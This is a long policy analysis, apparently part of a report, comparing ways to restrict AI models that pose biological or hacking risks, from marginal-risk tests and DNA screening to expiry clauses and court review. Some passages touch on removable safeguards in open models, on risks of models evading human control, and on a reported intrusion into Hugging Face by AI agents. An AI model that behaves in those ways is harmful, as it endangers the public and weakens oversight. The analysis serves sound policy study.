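3. List the existing defences, such as DNA order screening and vaccines.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk, given those risks and defences.
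5. Ask how easily defences could adapt, perhaps with help from the same models.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis in six too incomplete to show that open models increase the risk to society. They stress that this doesn't make those studies wrong.

Early research on biology shows why it matters whether chatbots are compared with the internet. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* describes a study in which three groups of three or four students without scientific training used chatbots to plan an attack. The researchers concluded that chatbots would make pandemic-class agents widely accessible, but they did not compare the chatbots with the internet. In a later RAND study, 45 people used either the internet alone or the internet plus a chatbot, and those with the chatbot did not write significantly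 better plans. Both studies used models that are now years old, so they provide little evidence about today's risk.

A marginal-risk rule does very well on the first test. It justifies restricting a model only by the extra harm the model causes, so officials have no grounds to restrict one that adds none. The rule also suits a world with open-weight models, because withholding a model doesn't protect anyone from an equally capable one that people already have.

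Its weakness is that the baseline rises. Suppose officials allow any release that adds no more than five points to the best downloadable score. The hypothetical model adds three, so they allow it, and 45 becomes the new baseline. Ten such releases would all comply with the rule, yet together they would raise the baseline from 42 to 72, well above the best closed model in the example. The result is less restriction, the opposite of where Volokh's small steps usually lead.

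Officials could prevent this by freezing the baseline at 42. But once someone had published a model that scored 60, perhaps in another country, a frozen baseline would block the release of models that add nothing to what attackers already have. Timing is also a problem because if two developers plan to publish equally capable models in the same week, each can truthfully say that its own release will make little difference.

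The choice of baseline can decide a case by itself. A downloadable model that scores 45 seems harmless compared with a closed model that scores 60, but the closed model has filters and the downloadable one can lose its safeguards. Kapoor and colleagues want such comparisons to include how well a closed model's defences work in practice, because those defences sometimes fail. Tse and colleagues point out that a comparison on release day can't settle the matter, since people may fine-tune the model afterwards. They recommend explicit triggers for further evaluations.

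Judgements of marginal risk can also become outdated. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues rated the marginal risk of open models that find software flaws as low. They assumed that defenders would keep their better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically. Mythos Preview puts the second assumption in doubt, so nobody should apply the 2024 rating to an open-weight model of its class. The sixth step does show what would have to be checked again.

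Kapoor and colleagues don't offer their method as a complete rule for deciding on releases. It has no way to weigh the benefits of openness against the marginal risk, and it can't account for kinds of harm nobody has thought of.

### Managed access inside a general-purpose model

In September 2026 OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model. A small group of testers can use its strongest hacking capabilities, while the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. Anthropic similarly limits some biology capabilities. Axios reported in August that Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 targets, an important step in developing drugs, but that Anthropic's most capable model did not offer protein design to general users.

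An AI company can control which customers get which functions because the model's weights stay on its own servers. When a customer sends a request, a filter checks whether that customer is allowed to make it. If the request passes, the model answers, and another filter may check the answer before the customer sees it. The company can change a customer's access, or loosen a filter that blocks too many harmless requests, without retraining the model.

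Managed access comes closest to the original idea of a targeted control. The public can still use a model to translate a letter, because the reason for withholding a hacking function doesn't apply to translation. But it is hard to tell which requests belong to the restricted function. As Kapoor and colleagues point out, people who search for flaws in software aren't necessarily misusing a model, so a developer has to separate legitimate searches from malicious ones. Vetting users instead makes each decision easier, but honest defenders who aren't on the approved list can't use the function.

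Controls on a developer's server don't work on a model that people run themselves, because their requests never pass through that server. The developer also can't rely on restricting who downloads the weights. Meta tried to limit access to the weights of its first LLaMA model in 2023, but they spread anyway.

There are partial substitutes. Some people use open-weight models through hosting companies, which know what models their customers are running. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that developers could arrange some monitoring with these hosts. An attacker could avoid it by using his own hardware, though hardware for the largest models is expensive. A developer could also publish a version that never learned the dangerous skill and keep the full version on its servers. In the running example, biologists who had been checked could then use the full model online, while everyone could download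 the limited one. But if the developer publishes the full model, managed access is no longer possible.

### Purpose and end use

A rule can also depend on what a tool is for. The easiest case is a tool with no legitimate use, such as an app that undresses people in photographs. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) bans AI systems that generate or alter realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and those that produce child sexual abuse material. Both bans apply from 2 December 2026, according to a summary by the law firm Abreu Advogados, *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026).

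The bans won support quickly. The law firm Cuatrecasas reports in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that the European Commission's November 2025 proposal did not contain them. The member states' governments and the European Parliament each added a version, and both bans became law the following July in a regulation meant mainly to simplify AI rules.

Ordinary image generators have many legitimate uses, so the regulation treats them differently from dedicated apps. If a company doesn't intend its system to produce the banned material, putting it on the market is illegal only if the system produces such material as a foreseeable and repeatable result, without significant technical modification, and the company lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent this and correct misuse. Users break the rule only if they use a system for the purpose of making the material. According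 to the regulation's introductory text, the ban should not stop companies from developing the underlying technical ability.

The rule therefore covered general-purpose systems from the start, but it required their makers to take precautions instead of banning capabilities. For open-source releases, the introductory text says that corrective measures should be reasonable given how the provider distributes the system. If regulators count an hour of fine-tuning as a significant technical modification, a developer could meet its duty by publishing a model that refuses such requests, even though someone else could quickly remove the refusals.

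Kapoor and colleagues recommended something close to this in 2024. They thought it was generally infeasible to prevent people from getting image models, since many run on a phone or laptop. But they thought it was both feasible and right to crack down on versions tailored to making nonconsensual intimate images.

The part of the ban that covers dedicated tools passes the first test about as well as any rule could, because nobody has a legitimate use for these tools, as they would for a photo editor. The exceptions are small. For example, the ban on child abuse material exempts police investigations and tests of whether a system complies. But the same reasoning covers very little of the threat from pathogens or hacking. A vaccine researcher wants to know which mutations let a virus evade immunity, and a security team wants to know how to break into its own network. Hardly anyone would object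 to a ban on models tuned and advertised for making biological weapons, but a serious attacker could use an ordinary model instead.

A related rule in export law, section 744.4 of the US Export Administration Regulations, requires exporters to get a licence before sending even ordinary goods to a customer they know will use them to make biological weapons. The rule works best when a seller deals with a particular buyer. A developer who publishes a model's weights usually knows nothing about the people who download them, and US export rules have tended to exempt published software anyway.

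The developer of the hypothetical model intends it for general use and doesn't know of any attacker, so a purpose rule would allow the developer to publish the weights. A duty like the European one, extended to biology, would require the developer to add safeguards first, though people could still remove them.

### Physical steps outside AI

An AI-designed virus is only a file until somebody makes it, which usually requires buying synthetic DNA or RNA. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, from the think tank Institute for Progress, calls synthetic DNA the highest-leverage chokepoint for biological threats because almost every route to an engineered pandemic depends on it. Cost is no longer much of a barrier. The first laboratory-made poliovirus genome cost $300,000 in 2002, and the materials would now cost less than $1,000.

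According to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, a company screens an order by comparing the sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins and checking whether the customer seems suspicious. It then fills, delays or rejects the order. Many large suppliers screen voluntarily. The Trump administration withdrew the previous US screening framework in 2025 and promised a more enforceable one, and two bills are before Congress. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking the government to make screening mandatory.

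Screening orders for genetic material doesn't depend on where an attacker got the design. Someone who switches from a restricted biological model to a chatbot or a textbook still has to place the order, so switching between AI models, which undermines most narrow controls, doesn't help them avoid screening. The rule also gives officials little reason to restrict a chatbot's other functions, because its rationale is limited to dangerous genetic material.

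Screening offers less protection when attackers can choose between suppliers. Even if 90 per cent of suppliers screened their orders, an attacker who looked for one that didn't might never face a check. ChinaTalk puts about 34 per cent of the world's DNA suppliers in China, so American rules alone would leave a large gap. *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that many suppliers elsewhere, particularly in poorer countries, operate without explicit requirements, often because their governments have not yet considered the issue.

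AI may also make orders harder to judge. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* warns that better biological models could help people develop new pathogens and evade existing safeguards. A new sequence may not match anything in the screening databases.

*Verifiable Audit Trails for AI-Enabled Biological Design Tools* (Berke, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) proposes that design tools keep a signed record of how each sequence was produced, in a form that reveals tampering. DNA suppliers could then check where a design came from. The paper considers the technology mature and identifies larger obstacles: no organisation exists to run the system, the burden would fall unevenly on researchers, and few institutions have staff to review the records. If suppliers began to require these records, a rule on DNA orders would extend to the AI tools that produced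 the designs. Scope creep is therefore possible even here, though it would probably begin with biological tools.

The strategy that Guerra's team published in August (RAND, 2026) combines expanded screening of biological materials and their buyers with eight other measures. Three restrict information and AI tools, including through managed access and safeguards for open-source models. Two are meant to detect misuse by monitoring how people use AI models and by sharing warning signs between companies and governments. Three are meant to deter attackers through early warning, rapid response to outbreaks and the ability to trace an attack to its source.

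Several imperfect measures can add up to a strong defence. If an attacker had to get past four measures and each independently stopped 60 per cent of attempts, fewer than 3 per cent would succeed. In practice the odds aren't independent, because someone skilled enough to defeat one measure is more likely to defeat the next. Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, which summarises the RAND study, says that access controls might not affect states and other well-resourced groups at all, so the strategy depends more on deterrence against them. It also says that signs that look harmless individually can form a pattern, as when one person probes several AI models and then approaches several DNA suppliers, but that noticing the pattern requires a central system for sharing information.

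In an October podcast from RAND (2026), host Deanna Lee said the study focused on worst cases at least ten times the scale of the COVID-19 pandemic. A measure suited to such cases may do little about smaller attacks. For example, someone who grows bacteria from a natural source doesn't need to buy a genome. Hacking has no step equivalent to ordering DNA, because the whole attack can take place in software.

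A government that relied on physical controls would let the developer publish the hypothetical model and would screen the DNA orders of everyone who used it. RAND includes safeguards for open-source models, which suggests its researchers would not consider screening enough.

### Why an arbitrary line can hold

Most of these boundaries involve a number that someone could change. The economist Thomas Schelling explained why that can be a problem even if the number is reasonable. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he asked people where and when they would meet somebody in New York without having arranged a place or time. More than half chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Neither choice was better in itself than many others, but people picked it because the other person would probably expect it. Such a choice is now called a focal point.

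Schelling thought that rivals find limits in much the same way. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), he argued that "no gas" is a simple limit for two armies to keep, whereas "some gas" raises questions about how much, where and against whom. An army that used a little gas would not know what limit its enemy expected next. The same reasoning applies to nuclear weapons. The smallest American warheads of the 1960s were only a few times as powerful as the largest conventional bombs, so the difference in damage didn't justify a sharp line. The line has held since 1945 partly because there is no obvious place to stop once it is crossed.

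A rule can survive even though the reason for it would justify a broader one, if both sides recognise the line and expect any step across it to start an argument. A compute threshold lacks this protection. Round numbers can be focal points, as Schelling noticed in car salesmen's prices, but 10<sup>25</sup> and 10<sup>26</sup> are equally round, and Europe chose the first while the United States chose the second. "Expert level" is a little better because it is easy to remember, but officials could quietly change the test that defines it.

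Some AI boundaries mark a difference in kind, such as the one between a dedicated undressing app and a photo editor, or between an order for physical DNA and a question about DNA. The clearest line in AI policy is probably whether a developer has published a model's weights. Anyone can check this, and American officials used it when they exempted open models from their August framework.

The line between published and unpublished weights doesn't correspond to any particular hazard, which makes a narrow exception harder to defend. "Never restrict open weights" and "never publish the weights of a powerful model" are both simple positions that people could rally around. A targeted control falls between them, where the possible lines mostly differ in degree. A complete ban on training open models with the most dangerous virus data would partly avoid this problem, because a total ban is easier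 to defend than a limit on the amount of data.

Focal points also have limits. Armies crossed the 38th parallel in Korea in both directions, even though it was a well-known line. Schelling was also writing about rivals who watch each other closely, whereas few people watch the threshold in a technical regulation.

### How the six compare

The table applies the three tests and gives each rule's answer to whether the developer may publish the hypothetical model.

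| Boundary | Does its reason stop at the line? | Can officials tell? | How much of the threat does it cover? | May the developer publish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | No, since risk has no step there | Yes, by calculation | Misses efficient and specially tuned models | Yes at 10<sup>26</sup>; restricted at 10<sup>25</sup> |
| Measured capability | Partly: right hazard, debatable pass mark | Roughly | Most of it, if officials can test and stop releases | No |
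| Marginal risk | Yes, but the line moves | Only with an agreed baseline | Less as open models improve | Yes, since it adds only three points |
| Managed access | Mostly | Better for users than for requests | Closed models only | Not with the restricted skill included |
| Purpose | Yes for dedicated tools | Yes for dedicated tools; intent is harder to prove | Little for pathogens or hacking | Yes |
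| Physical steps | Mostly | Yes for known sequences | Attacks that need bought DNA or RNA; no hacking | Yes, and suppliers screen orders |

None of the six boundaries passes all three tests for both biology and hacking. For biology, DNA screening comes closest. It restricts materials and their buyers rather than AI, so someone who wants models to stay open can support it without making an exception. For hacking, managed access is the most defensible, but it will cover less of the threat once open-weight models can do what the access-controlled models can.

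Neither of these deals with an open-weight model far more dangerous than anything people can already download. A rule for that case could combine capability with marginal risk. For example, a government could bar publication only if a model outscored the experts and also beat the best downloadable model by more than ten points. This rule would allow the hypothetical model, which adds only three points, but bar a model that scored 60. It would rarely apply, and it would stop covering a given level of skill once that skill was available.

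But a series of small releases could raise the baseline, and a developer abroad could ignore the rule. The ten-point margin is also arbitrary. Officials could change it to five after a scare or to twenty after a lobbying campaign, and no virologist could show that either figure was wrong.

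## Can time limits, courts and reviews hold a line that definitions cannot?

An arbitrary line is easier to accept if everyone knows when it will stop applying. Two officials who can't agree how dangerous a model is may still agree to hold it back for six months while engineers patch the software at water plants. A mistake in the definition also does less harm if the rule expires.

### Delay instead of prohibition

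In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner accepts most of the case for nonproliferation. She agrees that AI could make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or release new pathogens, that some people would try, and that society isn't ready to stop them. But she thinks trying indefinitely to keep such abilities from spreading, as Hendrycks and colleagues propose, would be both ineffective and bad for freedom.

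Toner's argument depends on whether a policy targets the frontier or a fixed capability. The frontier is the most capable models at any given time, whatever they can do. A fixed capability is a particular level of ability, such as being able to help a novice make smallpox in a garage. The best models cost more to train every year, so few companies can build them, and a government can watch those few. But once somebody has reached a given level, matching it gets cheaper every year, because chips improve and researchers find ways to train models with fewer calculations. She writes that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip a couple of years later. Terrorist misuse is a fixed-capability problem, because a model that can help make smallpox is no less dangerous after a better one comes out.

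She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a small nuclear weapon kept shrinking. Inspectors could start by monitoring large stocks of uranium and advanced enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to investigate anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Their work would become more invasive and less effective.

The same thing would happen with AI. Suppose a dangerous ability at first takes a month of training on 100,000 chips. If the computing power needed falls threefold a year, a month of training for the same ability will take about 1,200 chips after four years. If it falls sixfold a year, it will take about 77. Inspectors would by then have to visit university departments. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a study of how governments could monitor AI training, also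 concludes that monitoring must expand over time or cover a great deal of computing power from the start.

Toner would instead treat the gap between frontier models and widely available ones as an adaptation buffer, a period when people know what attackers will soon be able to do. They can use it to train infrastructure operators, build defensive software with the best models, screen DNA orders and stockpile protective equipment. Governments can lengthen the buffer by delaying the spread of a capability, for which Toner supports "limited, targeted nonproliferation efforts", or by recognising the capability earlier, for instance by testing whether models help novices with biology. She thought in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens.

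Toner doesn't promise that this will work. AI may advance too fast, several threats may arrive together, or someone may find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. Her argument covers only misuse by people, not AI systems that escape human control. She suspects that many advocates of nonproliferation really want a delay of a year or two, and her own view is close to that.

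### How long the buffer could last

Suppose a capability costs *C* to reproduce when it first appears, an attacker can spend *B*, and the cost falls by a factor of *k* every year. After *t* years the cost is *C* divided by *k*<sup>*t*</sup>. The buffer ends when that equals *B*, so its length in years is

*t* = ln(*C*/*B*) / ln(*k*).

If *C* is $100 million and *B* is $100,000, the cost has to fall by a factor of 1,000. The table shows how long that takes at three rates of decline, how long an attacker with $1 million would have to wait, and how much time a government would gain by doubling attackers' costs.

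| Yearly fall in cost | Buffer against $100,000 | Buffer against $1 million | Gained by doubling attackers' costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 6.3 years | 4.2 years | 7.6 months |
| 6-fold | 3.9 years | 2.6 years | 4.6 months |
| 60-fold | 1.7 years | 1.1 years | 2.0 months |

The rates come from estimates made in late 2025, which differ a lot. The lowest is about 3, from Gundlach and colleagues, quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. They looked at open models and separated out the effect of cheaper hardware. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many tests into one capability score, then estimates how much less computing power it takes each year to reach the same score. Its central estimate is a factor of 6, with a range from 1 (no fall) to 50.

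The figure of 60 comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit. The paper tracks the models that reached each level of capability with the least computing power between 2023 and 2025. A weighted average gives 60 and the median gives 16. The paper forecast about 20 for the following year, with an 80 per cent chance of a figure between 2 and 200, which would put the buffer between 1.3 and 10 years. The high figure probably overstates the danger from a small group of terrorists, who are unlikely to be as efficient as the world's most efficient developers. Sixtyfold yearly falls also can't continue for long, because after four years the month of training on 100,000 chips would take a single chip less than six hours.

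All three figures measure computing power rather than money. The price of hardware also falls by a factor of about 1.3 each year, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Including that decline would raise the 3 to 3.9 and shorten the longest buffer in the table from 6.3 years to 5.1.

They also measure general ability, not skill with viruses or computer networks. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* adds that much of the improvement may come from better training data rather than better algorithms. If so, the cost may fall more slowly for abilities that depend on data few people have, such as the virus measurements that Bloomfield and colleagues want to keep in secure systems.

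The last column is useful even with this much uncertainty. Doubling what an attacker has to pay, perhaps through chip controls, gains less than eight months at the slowest rate and two months at the fastest, while recognising a dangerous capability six months earlier gains six months whatever the rate.

### What happens when someone publishes the weights

The formula assumes that the attacker has to train a model. If a developer publishes a model with the same capability, the attacker only has to download it, remove its safeguards and find a computer to run it on.

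*An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, from the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, reports AISI's estimate that the best open Chinese models trail the closed frontier on hacking tasks by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months in 2025. Seven months is about a third of the shortest buffer against $100,000 in the table and less than a tenth of the longest. At least for hacking, then, how fast training gets cheaper matters less than what a few developers of open-weight models decide to publish.

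A national law can influence only some of those decisions. If the United States made its own developers wait a year and a Chinese company published an equivalent model after six months, the buffer would last only six months. For the other six, the law would delay American developers but not attackers. AISI's figure is for hacking, and the lag may be different in biology.

A short buffer also limits which defences are realistic. A government can buy masks within months, and a software company can fix a known flaw in days, but a universal flu vaccine or a new control system for a water plant takes years. Unless work on these slower defences starts before the capability appears, the buffer will end before they are ready. This makes forecasting more valuable than the formula alone implies.

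### Who ends a temporary control?

The Commerce Department's June directive against Fable 5 turned out to be temporary, but it had no published end date. The department lifted it after negotiating privately with Anthropic. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* notes that the department often explains its restrictions in the Federal Register but did not do so here, so the next company has no guide to getting a restriction lifted. Officials reportedly gave Anthropic as little as ninety minutes to comply. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders signed an open letter arguing that Fable 5 was not uniquely dangerous, but there was no public standard for checking this claim. The Council wants Congress to legislate, because one administration can easily undo another's executive measures.

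A control meant to buy time could end on a set date, when the capability becomes widely available, or when defences are ready. The first two conditions are fairly easy to check. The third, though it sounds the most sensible, could keep a control in force permanently, because some hospital will always be running old software. Wide availability seems the most principled end point, because after that the restriction no longer keeps the capability from anyone. It would also pass the first of the three tests, since the rule would end when the reason for it did.

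Temporary controls could still add up to a permanent one. Suppose a new dangerous ability appears every four months and the government delays each for a year. After the first year, three delays will always be in force as long as new abilities keep appearing. If companies only block functions, the public will always be missing three functions but will get each one after a year. If developers have to withhold whole models, people who rely on open weights will always be about a year behind, because each new model is likely to have some recently discovered dangerous ability.

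Being permanently a year behind is a real disadvantage, but it isn't the escalation that critics of narrow controls predict. Open-weight models already trail the frontier by months, and Toner considers that lag valuable. The critics would be right if the delays grew from one year to two, or if officials began to delay abilities that worried nobody when the scheme began. Anyone could check for both if the government published a list of its delays, with dates and reasons.

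### Whether defenders use the time

On 24 October 2026 the British government announced the AI Biosecurity Lab, which is meant to do the sort of work Toner had in mind. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), it will use frontier AI to detect biological threats earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. The Lab will be an independent non-profit and will work with public health, animal health and defence agencies.

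The government is providing £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million more, mostly as credits for using their models and computing power, along with trusted access to their models. Credits don't pay for laboratory staff or clinical trials, so the Lab has less money to spend than the headline figure of £300 million implies. Trusted access does show how a restriction and a defence can support each other, because the Lab can use abilities that the companies withhold from the public. But the Lab has no results yet, and it was announced the year after Toner judged that the buffer for known pathogens had begun.

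Restrictions can also slow defenders down. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. When Hugging Face's staff asked leading models to help analyse the attack, the models' safeguards blocked the requests, according to the Manhattan Institute. The staff finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model they ran on their own servers. A rural hospital with less technical expertise might not have known what else to try. A buffer is useful only if defenders get access before they need it, and Anthropic has estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations will eventually need the strongest hacking tools.

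### Writing the end date into law

An expiry clause makes a control lapse unless someone renews it. The most detailed recent example is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the US House in July. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident would have to involve help with a weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading human control.

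The Secretary could begin with a provisional order, which would lapse after at most 45 days. A final order would require written findings and would lapse after 90 days. The Secretary could renew it any number of times, but each renewal would need a new finding based on the facts at that time. She would have to lift an order early if the risk ended. She would also have to publish every final order, renewal and rescission, with sensitive details removed.

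Without a renewal, a provisional order followed by a final one could therefore last up to 135 days. That is about the lower end of AISI's estimate for how long open-weight models take to catch up in hacking. One renewal would bring the total to 225 days, which is longer than the upper end. By then, the Secretary might find it hard to show that the restriction still protected anyone.

An expiry clause forces officials to decide whether to renew an order, but renewal can become routine. A final order needs four renewals to last more than a year. If officials renewed 95 per cent of the orders that came up each time, about 81 per cent of final orders would last that long. If they renewed 70 per cent, about 24 per cent would.

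Several other provisions address what went wrong in June. An order could apply to particular users, purposes or means of access, so the Secretary could suspend a hacking function and leave the rest of a model running. The emergency procedure would be the only way any official, including the president, could restrict a developer's model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. For restrictions based substantially on such a risk, officials could no longer invoke the export law that Commerce used against Fable 5. An official who cited competition with China might still be able to use it.

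Unless the Secretary chose otherwise, an order would also cover fine-tuned versions of the model and any later model trained substantially on its outputs. This makes sense, since a developer could otherwise change a few weights and carry on. But an order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly acted with them, so it wouldn't bind a stranger who had already downloaded the weights.

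### Reviews that can remove things

Officials regularly review the US pathogen list and have removed agents as well as added them, which suggests that a review works best when officials can narrow a rule. The *FRONTIER Act* goes further by letting officials only narrow its coverage. It covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and officials would have to review that threshold at least every two years. They could raise it, but lowering it would take a new law.

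This is a strong defence against the quiet tightening that Volokh predicts in his small-change argument. But the law would then apply to frontier models rather than to a fixed capability. If the computing power needed for a given ability fell sixfold a year, an ability that took 10<sup>26</sup> operations when the law passed would take about 2.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> two years later, and officials couldn't lower the threshold to cover it. In effect, control over each ability would expire automatically as the computing power needed to reproduce it fell.

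Advocates of nonproliferation would see this as a serious gap, and it is one if the ability is making smallpox. A biological AI model would usually fall outside the law from the start, because it needs far less computing power and may not be general-purpose. The threshold makes sense only as part of a strategy like Toner's, in which others build defences in the meantime.

The definition of catastrophic risk also excludes information that people can already get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose model). This resembles the marginal-risk test of Kapoor and colleagues, but its baseline rises more slowly because answers from a rival's chatbot don't count. The exclusion might not have helped Anthropic, whose main defence of Fable 5 was that other AI models could do the same things. A court might still decide that help from those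 models was "publicly available" under another part of the definition.

### Asking a judge first

The *FRONTIER Act* would bar courts from reviewing a provisional order, except on constitutional claims, until a final order replaced it. A developer could ask the Commerce Department for a hearing on the provisional order. The June directive lasted 18 days, and a provisional order with the same effect could end before any judge considered whether it was justified.

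In October 2026 Anthropic proposed requiring a judge's approval before the government could halt an AI model. The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* reports that the company confirmed it was circulating a draft bill in Congress. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to halt a model's release or use. The model would have to pose a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's control. No other agency could suspend a model.

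Independent evaluators would examine the largest developers and their models and report any such risk to the department within 72 hours of completing an assessment. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes the proposal as an early, private draft and one of several that Congress is considering. The framework behind the proposal would limit the rules to developers of very large models with more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or more than $1 billion in annual AI research spending.

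Anthropic has an interest in this design because the government switched off its models without going to a judge. If the company's account of June is right, a judge would probably have refused to act. A judge would at least have seen the government's evidence, which the public still hasn't seen. But requiring a judge's approval first could cause delays when officials learn of a danger on a Friday evening, and some of the evidence might be classified. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to CNA.

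Both proposals still leave room for argument about where the line is. The figure of 50 casualties doesn't specify how likely those casualties must be. One official might act on a 1 in 1,000 chance of a pandemic, while another might wait until an attack seemed more likely than not. A court can't remove that disagreement, but it can make officials give reasons and let the developer answer them. Its decisions would gradually clarify what "imminent" means.

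Neither proposal had become law by 1 December 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democratic Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte. The new version would require more incident reports and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Democrats had just won majorities in both houses of Congress, so they could keep, strengthen or drop the limits on emergency orders.

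### What the Constitution would stop

American officials also face limits that an ordinary law can't change. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) considers how courts might treat policies that require government approval before a developer releases a model or that classify AI research as secret.

Mark and Scher think requiring approval would probably survive a First Amendment free speech challenge. Courts would treat it as an administrative prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get permission in advance under a procedure that protects the applicant. Model weights probably aren't protected speech anyway. Mark and Scher say the appeals court in Daniel Bernstein's encryption case distinguished code that only instructs a machine from code that communicates with people. That decision isn't binding, so the question remains open.

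Classifying research would be much harder. An order that stops a scientist from publishing is a classic prior restraint, which courts presume unconstitutional. The government would have to prove a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety.

If Mark and Scher are right, the Constitution is a substantial obstacle to controls on research papers, the last step that Kapoor and Narayanan fear, but not to earlier steps such as limits on open-weight models. This would reassure a university researcher more than a company that publishes weights. Mark and Scher both favour restricting dangerous models, and a lawyer for an open-model developer would no doubt make a stronger case that weights are speech.

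They also conclude that a licensing system would need a new law. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect Congress to explicitly authorise agency decisions of great economic and political importance. This supports Just Security's view that Executive Order 14409 conceded little by disclaiming licensing. But an agency that has to follow ordinary rule-making procedures may be too slow for AI, and delays make emergency orders more tempting.

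Courts may not restrain those orders consistently either. MeriTalk's *CRS Report Outlines Congressional Options in Anthropic Dispute* (2026) describes two lawsuits over the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A judge in California temporarily blocked the government, while an appeals panel in Washington declined to halt the Pentagon's restrictions. The cases concern military purchasing rather than the release of models, but they show how differently judges can respond when the government cites national security.

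### A schedule for opening models

The Manhattan Institute would instead limit delay by getting companies to promise when they will open their models. Leading AI companies want protection from antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors, so they can work together against security threats and against rivals who copy their models through distillation. The Institute proposes giving them that protection if they agree to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model has passed an independent risk evaluation.

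Under this plan, a company that kept its models closed would be breaking a commitment, so advocates of openness wouldn't have to persuade an official to lift a restriction. They would also get something in return for accepting a delay. But companies might decline the bargain if they thought open releases would cost them more than antitrust protection was worth.

The risk evaluation also brings back the problem of choosing a pass mark. If evaluators were strict, very few models might be released under the schedule. If they approved only models no more dangerous than those already available to download, the releases would add little risk but might not attract many users. The Institute wants American open models to be strong enough to beat Chinese ones, safe enough to publish and no threat to the companies' intellectual property, and it admits that the range of models that meet all three conditions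 may be narrow. It may be narrowest for coding models, because a model that is better at writing software is likely to be better at breaking into it.
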